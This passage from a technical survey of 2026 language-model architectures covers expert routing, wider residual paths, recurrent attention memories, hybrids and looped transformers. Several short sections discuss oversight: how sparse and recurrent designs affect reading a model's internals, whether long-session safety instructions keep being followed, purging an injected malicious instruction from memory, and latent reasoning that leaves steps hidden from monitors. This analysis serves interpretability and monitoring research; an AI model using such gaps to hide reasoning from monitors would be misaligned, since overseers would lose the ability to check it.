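Here fᵢ is the i-th expert. Without correction, routing tends to become lopsided, because an expert that receives more tokens learns more and is then sent even more of them. The chips that hold heavily used experts become a bottleneck, and the parameters of rarely used experts are wasted. To correct this, DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias when the expert is underused and lowering it when the expert is overloaded. A very small penalty in the loss also discourages extreme imbalance within a single text. In V4's first three expert layers, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's number in the vocabulary, so the choice is not learned.

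Developers have moved towards many small experts. V4-Pro activates 6 of 384 in each layer. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its active parameters as 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. K3 uses about the same fraction of its experts as V4-Pro but can combine them in far more ways, about 7 × 10³³ compared with about 4 trillion.

The main benefit seems to be greater knowledge. Earlier research cited by Wong and colleagues found that the number of facts such a model can memorise depends on its total parameters, not its active ones. DeepSeek's two models fit that pattern. V4-Flash, with less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters, has less knowledge, but its reasoning is comparable when it is allowed to run for longer.

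Wong and colleagues warn that the router needs too much computation when a layer has very many experts, because it has to score all of them. This is not yet a problem in frontier models. V4-Pro's router needs about 2.8 million multiplications per token in each layer, against roughly 400 million for the six experts it picks. With tens of thousands of tiny experts, the router would take a larger share of the computation. Wong and colleagues compress the token's vector to r numbers before scoring, which cuts the multiplications needed to score M experts from M·h to (M + h)·r, where h is the vector's original length. With h = 2,048 and r = 16, a layer can have about 128 times as many experts for the same computation. In their experiments, the extra experts improved answers to factual questions and left reasoning about the same.

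Routing also makes training less stable, because a tiny change in the scores can send a token to a different expert. In V4, routing seemed to worsen the extreme values that accompanied the jumps in loss. DeepSeek's remedy was to use slightly out-of-date parameters to choose the experts. This added about 20 per cent to the running time, so the software does it only after a jump.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. The serving software generates the answers and the training software computes the gradients, and small numerical differences between the two can cause them to use different experts for the same token. Training then adjusts parameters that weren't used to produce the answer. DeepSeek records which experts the serving software used and forces the training software to use the same ones, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls crucial for stability.

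### Wider residual paths

The four parallel streams in V4's residual path come from a design called hyper-connections. If the streams form the rows of a matrix X, the update is

X′ = BX + C·F(AX)

A combines the four streams into one input for the attention or expert operation F. C sets how much of the result goes to each stream, and B mixes the streams with one another. F still receives and returns a single vector of the usual length, so its design does not change. The model has more room to carry information between layers, with little extra arithmetic.

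The trouble comes from B, because information from the first layer reaches the last one through the product of all the B matrices in between. V4-Pro has 61 layers with two operations each, so the product has about 122 factors. If every B enlarged some pattern by 5 per cent, the pattern would grow about 385-fold by the end. If every B shrank it by 5 per cent, about 0.2 per cent would remain. Gradients pass back through the same product, so they can explode or vanish too.

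DeepSeek prevents the explosion by making B doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are never negative and that every row and every column adds up to one. Take two streams holding the values 10 and 2, with

B = [0.7 0.3; 0.3 0.7]

The new values are 7.6 and 4.4. Each is a weighted average of the old ones because each row of B adds up to one, and their total is still 12 because each column also adds up to one. Any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of matrices that reorder the streams. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of X, so multiplying X by B can't increase it. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the bound holds at any depth. The total across the streams stays the same, but differences between them can still shrink.

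To obtain such a matrix, the model takes the exponential of each entry in a raw matrix, which makes every entry positive. It then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The bound applies only to the mixing, so what F adds can still grow.

The mixing may not be worthwhile. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, trained versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active.

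| Residual path | Loss | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Four streams, free mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic mixing | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from having four streams and learning how to read from and write to them. Constrained mixing adds almost nothing. Free mixing does slightly better but brings back the risk of instability, which may not show up at 15 billion parameters.

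The extra streams also slow training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's design added less than 1 per cent to the operations but 7 to 27 per cent to training time, because the chip has to keep moving four vectors in and out of memory. Their own version drops the mixing and reads the streams once for every four successive operations. It added 2.4 per cent to training time at the largest width they tested and performed about as well as DeepSeek's design in models of up to 30 billion parameters.

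### Attention across layers

Kimi K3 changes the residual path differently. Its attention residuals let each operation read selectively from earlier layers, much as ordinary attention reads selectively from earlier tokens. To limit the overhead, Moonshot divided the 93 layers into eight blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each operation draws on at most nine sources: the running sum inside its own block, summaries of the finished blocks, and the original token embedding. A learned query for each operation sets the weights on these sources.

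According to Raschka, Moonshot reports a small but consistent improvement, with an overhead of about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use. The overhead for DeepSeek's design is 7 to 27 per cent, but the two designs can't be ranked on these figures because they come from different models and software. Both overheads are modest for a change that affects every layer.

### What people can still see inside

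None of these changes affects the written reasoning. The model still produces text one token at a time, so a monitor that reads its reasoning or logs its commands works as before. Fine-tuning also works if the software handles the routing correctly. The changes do complicate work for researchers who study the internal computation.

Sparse attention makes it clearer which earlier tokens directly influence a layer's output. In full attention, every earlier token has some influence, however small, whereas in a DSA layer only the 2,048 selected tokens have any direct influence, and the list of them is easy to record. Information from an unselected token may still arrive indirectly, through a selected token that read it in an earlier layer. Attention weights are also an incomplete explanation because, as Singh points out, they do not reliably identify the procedure a model is carrying out.

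V4's compression makes that evidence less precise, because a high weight on a heavily compressed entry points to a stretch of 128 tokens rather than a single word. Selection could also matter for control over long sessions. A compressed sparse layer can directly read a safety instruction from the start of a million-token session only if the instruction is selected for one of 1,024 places, and elsewhere the instruction is averaged with its neighbours. Good retrieval scores suggest that models can find such an instruction when asked about it, but they don't show that models will keep obeying it when nothing in the current text refers to it.

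With mixture of experts, researchers can log which experts handled each token, but they have more components to examine, and one behaviour may be spread over many of them. If routing is inconsistent, the model people test may also differ slightly from the one they deploy. DeepSeek wrote V4's kernels to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and deployment, which removes that difference when both run the same parameters.

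Many interpretability tools read the residual path as one vector per layer. With four streams they need a new convention, such as reading the combined input AX that the next operation receives. Leaving out the mixing makes this easier, because each operation's contribution then stays unchanged in the streams, so researchers can trace it forward. Attention residuals break up the single running sum, but their weights show which depths each operation draws on, which an ordinary residual path does not. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* maps these weights over a million tokens of text for several smaller models.

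## Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Sparse and compressed attention make long texts less work to process, but the key-value cache still grows with every token. A recurrent layer replaces this cache with a fixed-size memory that it updates once per token, so the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. The LSTM also worked this way, but it had to process training text in order. A newer family of recurrent layers removes this restriction, and developers now combine these layers with attention in hybrid models. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers are recurrent.

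### From attention to a matrix

An attention layer has to keep every key because it cannot compute exp(q·kⱼ/√d) until it knows the query q. Linear attention drops the exponential, along with the division that makes the weights add up to one. Rearranging what remains gives

output = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Sq

Each vⱼkⱼᵀ is a square table of numbers, in which row a, column b holds the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. S is the sum of these tables, and its size does not depend on the length of the text. To take in a new token, the layer computes

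S′ = S + vkᵀ

and to read the memory it multiplies S by the query. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, give the same derivation with an extra function on the queries and keys, which approximates the missing exponential.

If all keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, a query equal to kᵢ returns exactly vᵢ, because kⱼ·kᵢ is zero for every other token. Real keys overlap, so a query also returns parts of other values. SGLang's guide to Kimi K3's architecture gives the example of two keys separated by an angle θ, where a query for v₁ returns v₁ + cos θ·v₂. At 60 degrees, that is v₁ plus half of v₂. K3's keys have 128 numbers per head, and at most 128 directions can be at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions, so some interference is inevitable in a long text.

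### Forgetting and overwriting

One remedy is to let old entries fade:

S′ = αS + vkᵀ

Here α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.99, an entry keeps 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000. If α were constant, a character's name would fade as fast as a comma, so newer layers compute α from the current token. State-space models use a similar rule, derived from the equation for physical systems with an internal state, h′ = Ah + Bx. Mamba, the best known, makes the update depend on the current token. Its successor, Mamba-2, uses one fading factor per head.

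Fading does not correct a mistake. If a text assigns a key the value 1 and later the value 4, a purely additive memory returns 5. The delta rule instead measures how wrong the memory is before writing to it. The recall error for the new pair is

½‖Sk − v‖²

and its gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. One step of gradient descent with step size β gives

S′ = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

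where I is the identity matrix. When k has length one, asking for the same key afterwards returns (1 − β)Sk + βv. With β = 1 the memory now returns 4, and with β = 0.5 it returns 2.5. Anything stored at right angles to k stays as it was. This is the rule of ordinary training, θ ← θ − ηg, but it changes only the memory and leaves the model's parameters alone. Some designs take the idea further and train larger memories during use.

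Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with a fading factor α for each head. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot introduced in *Kimi Linear* in 2025, gives each dimension of the key its own factor:

S′ = S·Diag(α)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

A head can then forget what it stored along some dimensions within a sentence and keep the rest for pages. Fading also carries information about word order, because older entries have faded more, and K3 uses no other position encoding. The finer control seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

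All these updates are linear in S, so two in a row can be combined into one. During training, chips can therefore compute the combined effect of each chunk of text in parallel and then join the results. An LSTM applies a non-linear function at every step, so its updates can't be combined this way.

### How much memory K3 saves

K3's other 24 layers use attention with a compressed cache. SGLang's figures imply 576 numbers per token in each of these layers, at two bytes per number. For a text of 2²⁰ tokens, about a million, the cache takes

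24 × 576 × 2 bytes × 2²⁰ = 27 gibibytes

If all 93 layers kept such a cache, it would take about 105. Each of the 69 recurrent layers has 96 heads, and each head stores a 128 × 128 matrix, for a total of about 109 million numbers. At four bytes each, these take 434 megabytes, which agrees with SGLang's figure of 54 megabytes on each of eight chips. After about 5,500 tokens, the recurrent layers use less memory than they would with a cache.

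This is a large saving, but attention can be compressed further without recurrent layers. By vLLM's earlier estimate, DeepSeek-V4 needs only 9.62 gibibytes at the same length.

### The limit on exact recall

A memory of B bits can hold at most B bits of information about the text, whatever its update rule. To return any one of N unrelated values of b bits each, it needs at least N × b bits. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* describes a small test of this limit. A recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers failed to retrieve the right item 99.4 per cent of the time. Adding one attention layer reduced the error to zero, but it also added a growing cache, so the two models did not have equal memory.

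In a model of K3's size, finding one item among many with overlapping keys is probably harder than fitting them all in memory. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would fit into about 2 megabytes, and K3 has 434 megabytes. The remaining attention layers can find individual items because they store each token separately.

### Keeping track of changes

Recurrence may also add an ability that transformers lack. For example, a model might be given a program that swaps the contents of five variables thousands of times, and have to report the final value of one of them. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this in a single pass for programs of every length, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. A recurrent layer can store the current arrangement and update it at each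 swap.

Only some recurrent layers can do this, and Mamba is not among them. The delta rule can, with one adjustment. Take the key k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1,

I − kkᵀ = [½ ½; ½ ½]

which replaces two stored values with their average and loses track of which was which. With β = 2,

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which swaps them. Most models keep β between 0 and 1, so they cannot make this swap in one update. The Allen Institute for AI doubled the range in its Olmo Hybrid model, but Moonshot did not do so in Kimi Linear or K3. Whatever K3 gains from recurrence, it does not come from this construction.

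Merrill and colleagues also prove, under the same conjecture, that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can alone. In one example, a program swaps five pointers many times and then uses one of them to look up a bit in a long list. Recurrent layers track the pointers, and attention finds the bit. In experiments with small trained models, the hybrid stayed accurate as the list and number of swaps grew, while the pure transformer and pure recurrent model got worse.

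A transformer can overcome its limit by writing out intermediate steps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that hybrids need to write less on some problems.

### Transformers and hybrids compared

These proofs concern artificial problems. Merrill and colleagues tested whether hybrids also predict ordinary text better by training Olmo Hybrid to match an existing 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3. A quarter of Olmo 3's layers use full attention, and the rest attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the windowed ones with Gated DeltaNet. Each Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 mebibyte of memory, compared with 16 for a comparable windowed layer.

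In training on up to 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss with 35 per cent fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. It saved the same proportions of computation, so the compute-equivalent gains are about 1.5× and 2×. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 to 19.6). It scored higher in code after a further stage of training, but that stage followed the recipe of a larger Olmo model with a doubled batch size, so the comparison is less controlled.

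The hybrid's advantage also grew with the length of the text, as scores on the RULER benchmark show.

| Model and method of extending it to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, position encoding rescaled | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encoding rescaled | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encoding removed | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues highlight the hybrid's 14.1-point lead at 64,000 tokens, but more than half of it comes from removing the position encoding. When both models use the same method, the hybrid leads by 6 points. This experiment shows that a recurrent memory beats a short window in three quarters of the layers, which is easier than beating full attention in all of them.

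In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) ran both models on the same texts and compared the probability each gave to every next token to see which predictions improved. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9 per cent more probability when it was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4 per cent more when it was a function word, such as "of" or "the". The advantage almost disappeared when the token continued a long phrase that had already appeared, which attention can look up.

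Artificial tests showed the same division. The hybrid was better at remembering which person had which attribute, and stayed above chance at every distance up to 1,024 tokens, while the transformer was better at closing an open bracket. These results partly fit the theory, but the proofs about swaps don't fully explain them, because remembering a fixed attribute doesn't require long chains of updates.

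Li and Merrill also compared three models with a billion parameters each: a transformer, a hybrid and one with only recurrent layers. Late in training, the transformer and the purely recurrent model had about the same average loss, but this average did not show the recurrent model's weaker recall. Its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than the transformer's on repeated five-token phrases, which was offset by a lower loss on new content words.

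### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax's MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 models used full attention in one layer out of eight and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention with fading but no delta rule, in the others. The company then found a weakness that its early tests had missed, and it went back to full attention in all 62 layers for M2.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the choice of full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. In small experiments and on the standard benchmarks of the time, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention. At larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts from different places. MiniMax built tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether the tests would still predict performance in an even larger model. M1 also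 had serious numerical precision problems during reinforcement learning.

Serving the model would have been difficult as well. Many requests start with the same text, such as the files of a software project, so a server saves work by reusing the cache for that text. An attention cache only gains entries, so any number of requests can share its beginning. A recurrent memory overwrites itself, so a server that has processed text beyond the shared part cannot recover the earlier state unless it saved a copy. Speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, also requires returning to an earlier state when the large model rejects a draft. Recurrent states are also more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic. Sun thought all of these problems looked solvable.

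MiniMax also tried replacing some of the full attention with sliding windows, in a separate experiment that is often confused with this one. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the two versions scored equally on two retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens. On a word-extraction task at 128,000 tokens, the windowed model scored 72 and the full-attention model 90. The windowed model did better on some agent and instruction-following tests. The word-extraction result is evidence against windows, which lose distant tokens completely, but it provides little evidence about recurrent memory.

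For M3, MiniMax chose sparse attention, which selects blocks of earlier tokens and reads their uncompressed keys and values. These stay in an ordinary cache, so requests can still share them. VentureBeat reported before the release that, at a million tokens, M3's attention was 9.7 times faster than M2's when processing the input and 15.6 times faster when generating text. MiniMax has since released M3 with open weights, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks it above the other open models in its comparison at avoiding false answers to factual questions.

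### Moonshot's commitment to recurrent layers

Moonshot had the same problems but kept the recurrent layers. In Kimi Linear, K3's forerunner, these layers cut memory use by up to 75 per cent and made output up to six times faster at a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. When requests share text, SGLang stores read-only snapshots of the recurrent memory and gives each new request its own copy to overwrite.

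The engineering is worthwhile because Moonshot AI charges $3.00 per million input tokens, but only $0.30 per million for those already in the cache. It says that more than 90 per cent of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. At 90 per cent, the average price is $0.57 per million. A recurrent model that could not reuse text would be hard to sell to programmers, however much memory it saved.

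K3.1 Pro kept all 69 KDA layers. Its 24 sparse-attention layers still store every token, so switching from full attention reduces how much of the cache is read but not its size. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot started from the finished K3 and also gave the model extensive reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro came first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. Its price is a third lower than K3's, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Neither the ranking nor the price shows how much the new attention contributed.

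Both companies now use sparse attention to look up individual tokens, but they disagree about what the other layers should do. Moonshot's greater success with recurrence could be due to KDA's better update rule, to having full attention in a quarter of the layers instead of an eighth, or to better software. Nobody has published a comparison at this scale that separates these explanations. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases and found growing use of hybrids but no single winning design. The strongest open models still had some way of retrieving individual tokens.

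### Converting a trained transformer

Developers can also turn an existing transformer into a hybrid, as Raje and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL-0530. In each model, they kept every fourth attention layer and replaced the other 27 of the 36 with Gated DeltaNet, reusing the original parameters where they fitted.

Training then had three stages. First, each new layer learned to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced. Next, the whole hybrid learned to match the original model's next-token probabilities on a fixed set of texts. Earlier methods mostly stopped there, and their models often produced repetition or nonsense in long answers. An early mistake changes both the text and the memory that summarises it, and these models had not been trained to recover from their own mistakes. To address this, the last stage had the hybrid write its own answers and trained it to match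 the original model's probabilities at every token. The answers started at 512 tokens and grew to as many as 32,000.

The whole process used only 3 billion tokens. Both hybrids matched the originals at finding planted facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they scored 92 and 93.8 per cent, against 96.4 and 97 for the originals. Across several mathematics tests they averaged 67.6 and 72.2 per cent, keeping 83 and 93 per cent of the originals' performance. The best earlier method averaged 21.6 per cent on these tests.

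MiniMax had less success when it tried to convert a model to sliding windows by continuing its pretraining. Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that retrieve information form early in training and are hard to change later. Raje and colleagues kept training the remaining attention layers, which may have helped those layers take over retrieval. Their models were much smaller than M2, though, and they did not test the context lengths at which MiniMax saw the largest losses.

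Converting image models can take even less compute. *ET* (Guo, Lu et al., 2026) keeps exact attention for nearby patches and a few important distant ones, and summarises the rest in a fixed-size state. It fits the new parameters by least squares, without gradients. For one image classifier, this took 31 seconds on a single chip and lowered accuracy by 0.19 percentage points. The result may not carry over to language models, because an image of 196 patches is too short to test memory over long distances.

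### Looking inside a recurrent memory

Researchers often begin studying a transformer by looking at its attention weights, but only 24 of K3's layers have any. Each entry in the recurrent matrix mixes contributions from the whole text, so the matrix has no separate place for each token.

The mathematics does allow a partial substitute. Because the updates are linear, researchers can expand the memory into a sum over all earlier tokens. In KDA, the weight of token s in the output at token t is

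w = βₛ kₛᵀMₛ₊₁···Mₜqₜ, with Mᵤ = Diag(αᵤ)(I − βᵤkᵤkᵤᵀ)

The output is then a weighted sum of values, as in attention. These weights are harder to interpret than attention weights because they can be negative and do not add up to one. Some influences are also hard to see in them. If a later token erased a fact, the only trace is a smaller weight on the token that introduced it. Calculating all the weights also requires the quadratic computation that the recurrent layer avoids. This is acceptable for studying a short passage but not for monitoring a million-token session.

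Tools that read or edit the residual path depend less on attention. Recurrent layers still add their outputs to that path, so these tools need no new theory, although researchers would have to check that they work as well. The memory itself also has some regular structure. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes copying a recurrent state from one model to another with a simple correction for each head, though this doesn't explain what the state contains. Singh treats it as an open question whether the standard tools work as well even for attention with a compressed cache.

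Removing information is also harder with a recurrent memory. If an agent reads a malicious instruction, an operator can delete the corresponding entries from an attention cache, though later entries may already reflect the instruction. A recurrent memory has no entry to delete, so the operator has to return to a snapshot from before the instruction and reprocess the rest of the text.

Hybrids still write out their reasoning for monitors to read. But a model that can track changes in its memory needs to write fewer steps on some problems, and monitors cannot check the steps it leaves out.

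## Reasoning in internal loops instead of written text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps (chain of thought), because each token it writes triggers another pass through those layers. A looped transformer instead runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. This is a form of latent reasoning, in which intermediate results stay in internal vectors. Looping differs from the recurrence in Kimi K3, whose recurrent layers carry memory from earlier tokens to later ones, because a looped model repeats its computation at each position.

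Written text is a narrow channel for intermediate results. A token from DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, while the vector the model computes it from has 7,168 numbers. The key-value cache also passes information to later tokens, but only upwards through the network. Layer 10 can read what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 60 computed. A result from the last layers can return to the first layers only as a written token.

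*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains that Coconut, an early method, removes this restriction by feeding the model's final vector back in as the next input instead of a token. Each step still takes up a position in the sequence, so the cache grows as it does with written reasoning. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with looping, which adds steps without lengthening the sequence.

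### One looped transformer, step by step

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a looped language model called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two entry layers P turn the text x into vectors e. Four core layers R then run r times, and two exit layers C turn the result into next-token probabilities:

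e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r, output = C(sᵣ)

The starting state s₀ is random, but the core receives e on every repetition, so the final state depends on the question and hardly at all on s₀. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, about twice as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

During training, the number of repetitions varied at random around an average of about 32, so that the model would work with many different numbers of repetitions. Backpropagation covered only the last eight, which kept memory use constant. The first two training runs failed. In one, the vectors for all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous repetition, so it predicted text no better with 32 repetitions than with one. A different arrangement of normalisation steps and a much lower learning rate fixed these problems,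 and the third run continued for about 800 billion tokens.

Huginn solves none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark with one loop, and 42.1 per cent with 32. That comparison overstates the benefit of looping, because the model had rarely trained with so few loops. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained an otherwise identical model that used its eight layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, this model scored 2.2 per cent and the looped model 10.2 per cent. But looped training takes about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer, roughly nine times what the non-looped model needed. The experiment shows that a model can get better results from the same parameters by reusing them, but not that looping is better than spending the same computation on a larger model.

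Later results are also mostly about parameter efficiency. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that a shallow looped model nearly matches an ordinary one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, a looped language model that went through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, uses its parameters two to three times as efficiently. A model that needs three loops to match one three times its size saves memory but no computation, so this is not a compute-equivalent gain.

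A model with fewer parameters also stores fewer facts. On a set of science questions, Huginn scored 8 points below the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but only 4.2 points below when each question came with a relevant fact.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that looping also delays each token when the model runs, because the loops must run one after another, and uses more memory, because a standard cache stores separate keys and values for every loop. Keeping the keys and values for only four loops made Huginn's cache much smaller without lowering its score on a conversation benchmark. Huginn can also stop looping once its predictions settle, which took on average 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

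### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known looped models solve puzzles rather than write text. Their main test is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a model (HRM) with 27 million parameters, developed at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. It has two modules of four transformer layers each, one fast and one slow:

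z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), twice, then z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Here x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the states of the fast and slow modules. The model runs this cycle twice and produces a complete answer grid. An outer loop repeats the procedure up to 16 times, starting each round from the previous states, for up to 384 layers in total. Training uses deep supervision, which means the optimiser updates the parameters after every round by comparing that round's answer with the correct one.

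Within a round, backpropagation covers only the last step of each module. The justification is that if a loop has settled at a state z* that no longer changes, calculus gives the gradient there without going back through earlier steps. The exact formula contains the matrix

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + …

where J describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. HRM keeps only the first term, I. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objects that HRM takes this shortcut after four steps, when its states are still changing considerably.

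HRM scored 40.3 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Trained on only 1,000 examples for each task, it also solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5 per cent of a set of large mazes. The language models it was compared with, which reasoned in writing, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes.

### Where HRM's score came from

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The analysis then changed one part of the system at a time.

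The two-speed design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, used in place of the two modules without any tuning, scored within about 5 points of the original model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that the fast module alone performs about as well as the two together.

The outer loop contributed much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Repeated correction during training seems to have produced better parameters, and running more rounds on each new grid added less.

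The training data also explains a large part of the score. HRM trained on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles it was later tested on, though not on their test answers. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 training puzzles, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. At test time HRM receives an identifier for each puzzle instead of the puzzle's examples. It has learned to associate that identifier with the puzzle's rule, so it cannot attempt a puzzle that was absent from training. The $1.48 cost per puzzle includes this training.

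### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single network of two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer y and a working state z:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times, then y ← f(y, z), once

The model does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds, and backpropagation runs through all seven steps of the last repetition. On the Sudokus, this fuller gradient raised accuracy from 56.5 to 87.4 per cent. Using four layers instead of two lowered accuracy to 79.5 per cent, which Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects is due to overfitting on so few examples.

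Sudoku gives the clearest evidence that looping itself improves accuracy. With the same data, a two-layer network scored 63.2 per cent when each round applied 7 layers' worth of computation and 87.4 per cent when each round applied 42. Solving a hard Sudoku takes a long chain of deductions, whereas an ARC-AGI puzzle usually needs only a few transformations.

TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and won the first-place paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. It relies on the same puzzle identifiers as HRM, and its score drops to zero if they are wrong. It also solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answers. The released ARC-AGI-1 model reaches most of its final accuracy at the first step of recursion, so, as with HRM, looping at inference adds little to the score.

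### BDH-CQ

The company Pathway built a looped model that does not depend on such identifiers. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter system that reads a puzzle's examples into a recurrent memory, then loops over the new grid before producing an answer. Its parameters stay fixed, and it was not trained on the test puzzles.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | How it learns a puzzle's rule |
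|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0% | Trains on the examples |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | Trains on the examples |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | Trains on the examples |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | Not reported | Reads the examples |
| Grok 4, written reasoning (2025) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% | Reads the examples |

BDH-CQ scores lower than TRM, but it does a harder job and costs about $0.0007 per puzzle, against $1.76 for TRM. Pathway prefers to compare it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that scored 34.2 per cent at its low setting and cost about 11 times as much as BDH-CQ after a price cut. This comparison exaggerates the architecture's advantage, because Luna's figure is a selling price while BDH-CQ's is the cost of chip time. Luna is also a general language model, while BDH-CQ was trained entirely on ARC-style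 puzzles. Frontier models are much more accurate. A system built on Grok 4 reached 79.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, and Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* notes that many models now score far above BDH-CQ.

Pathway has not published a comparison with an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, which it would need to measure what looping contributes. When Engdahl and colleagues varied the amount of looping, the score rose from 21 per cent at low effort to 29.5 per cent at high effort, for a modest increase in cost. In another comparison, the model solved 111 of 400 puzzles at the minimum setting and 118 at the standard setting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

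Puzzles generated after training tested how far the learned rules extend. Given examples that sorted up to four bars by height, the system almost always sorted five correctly, but it sorted eight correctly in only 1 of 24 cases. An example with eight bars raised this to about half. Much of the design is secret. The people who audited the score are co-authors of the paper, but Live Science reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, also reproduced the score.

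### HRM-Text

Sapient then adapted HRM to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on 40 billion distinct tokens in 46 hours, for about $1,500. They report that it competes with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much computation.

Looping accounts for only part of that. The training text contained only instructions and responses, with no ordinary web pages. The loss covered only the responses, and each token in an instruction could attend to both earlier and later tokens in that instruction. Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time while holding computation constant.

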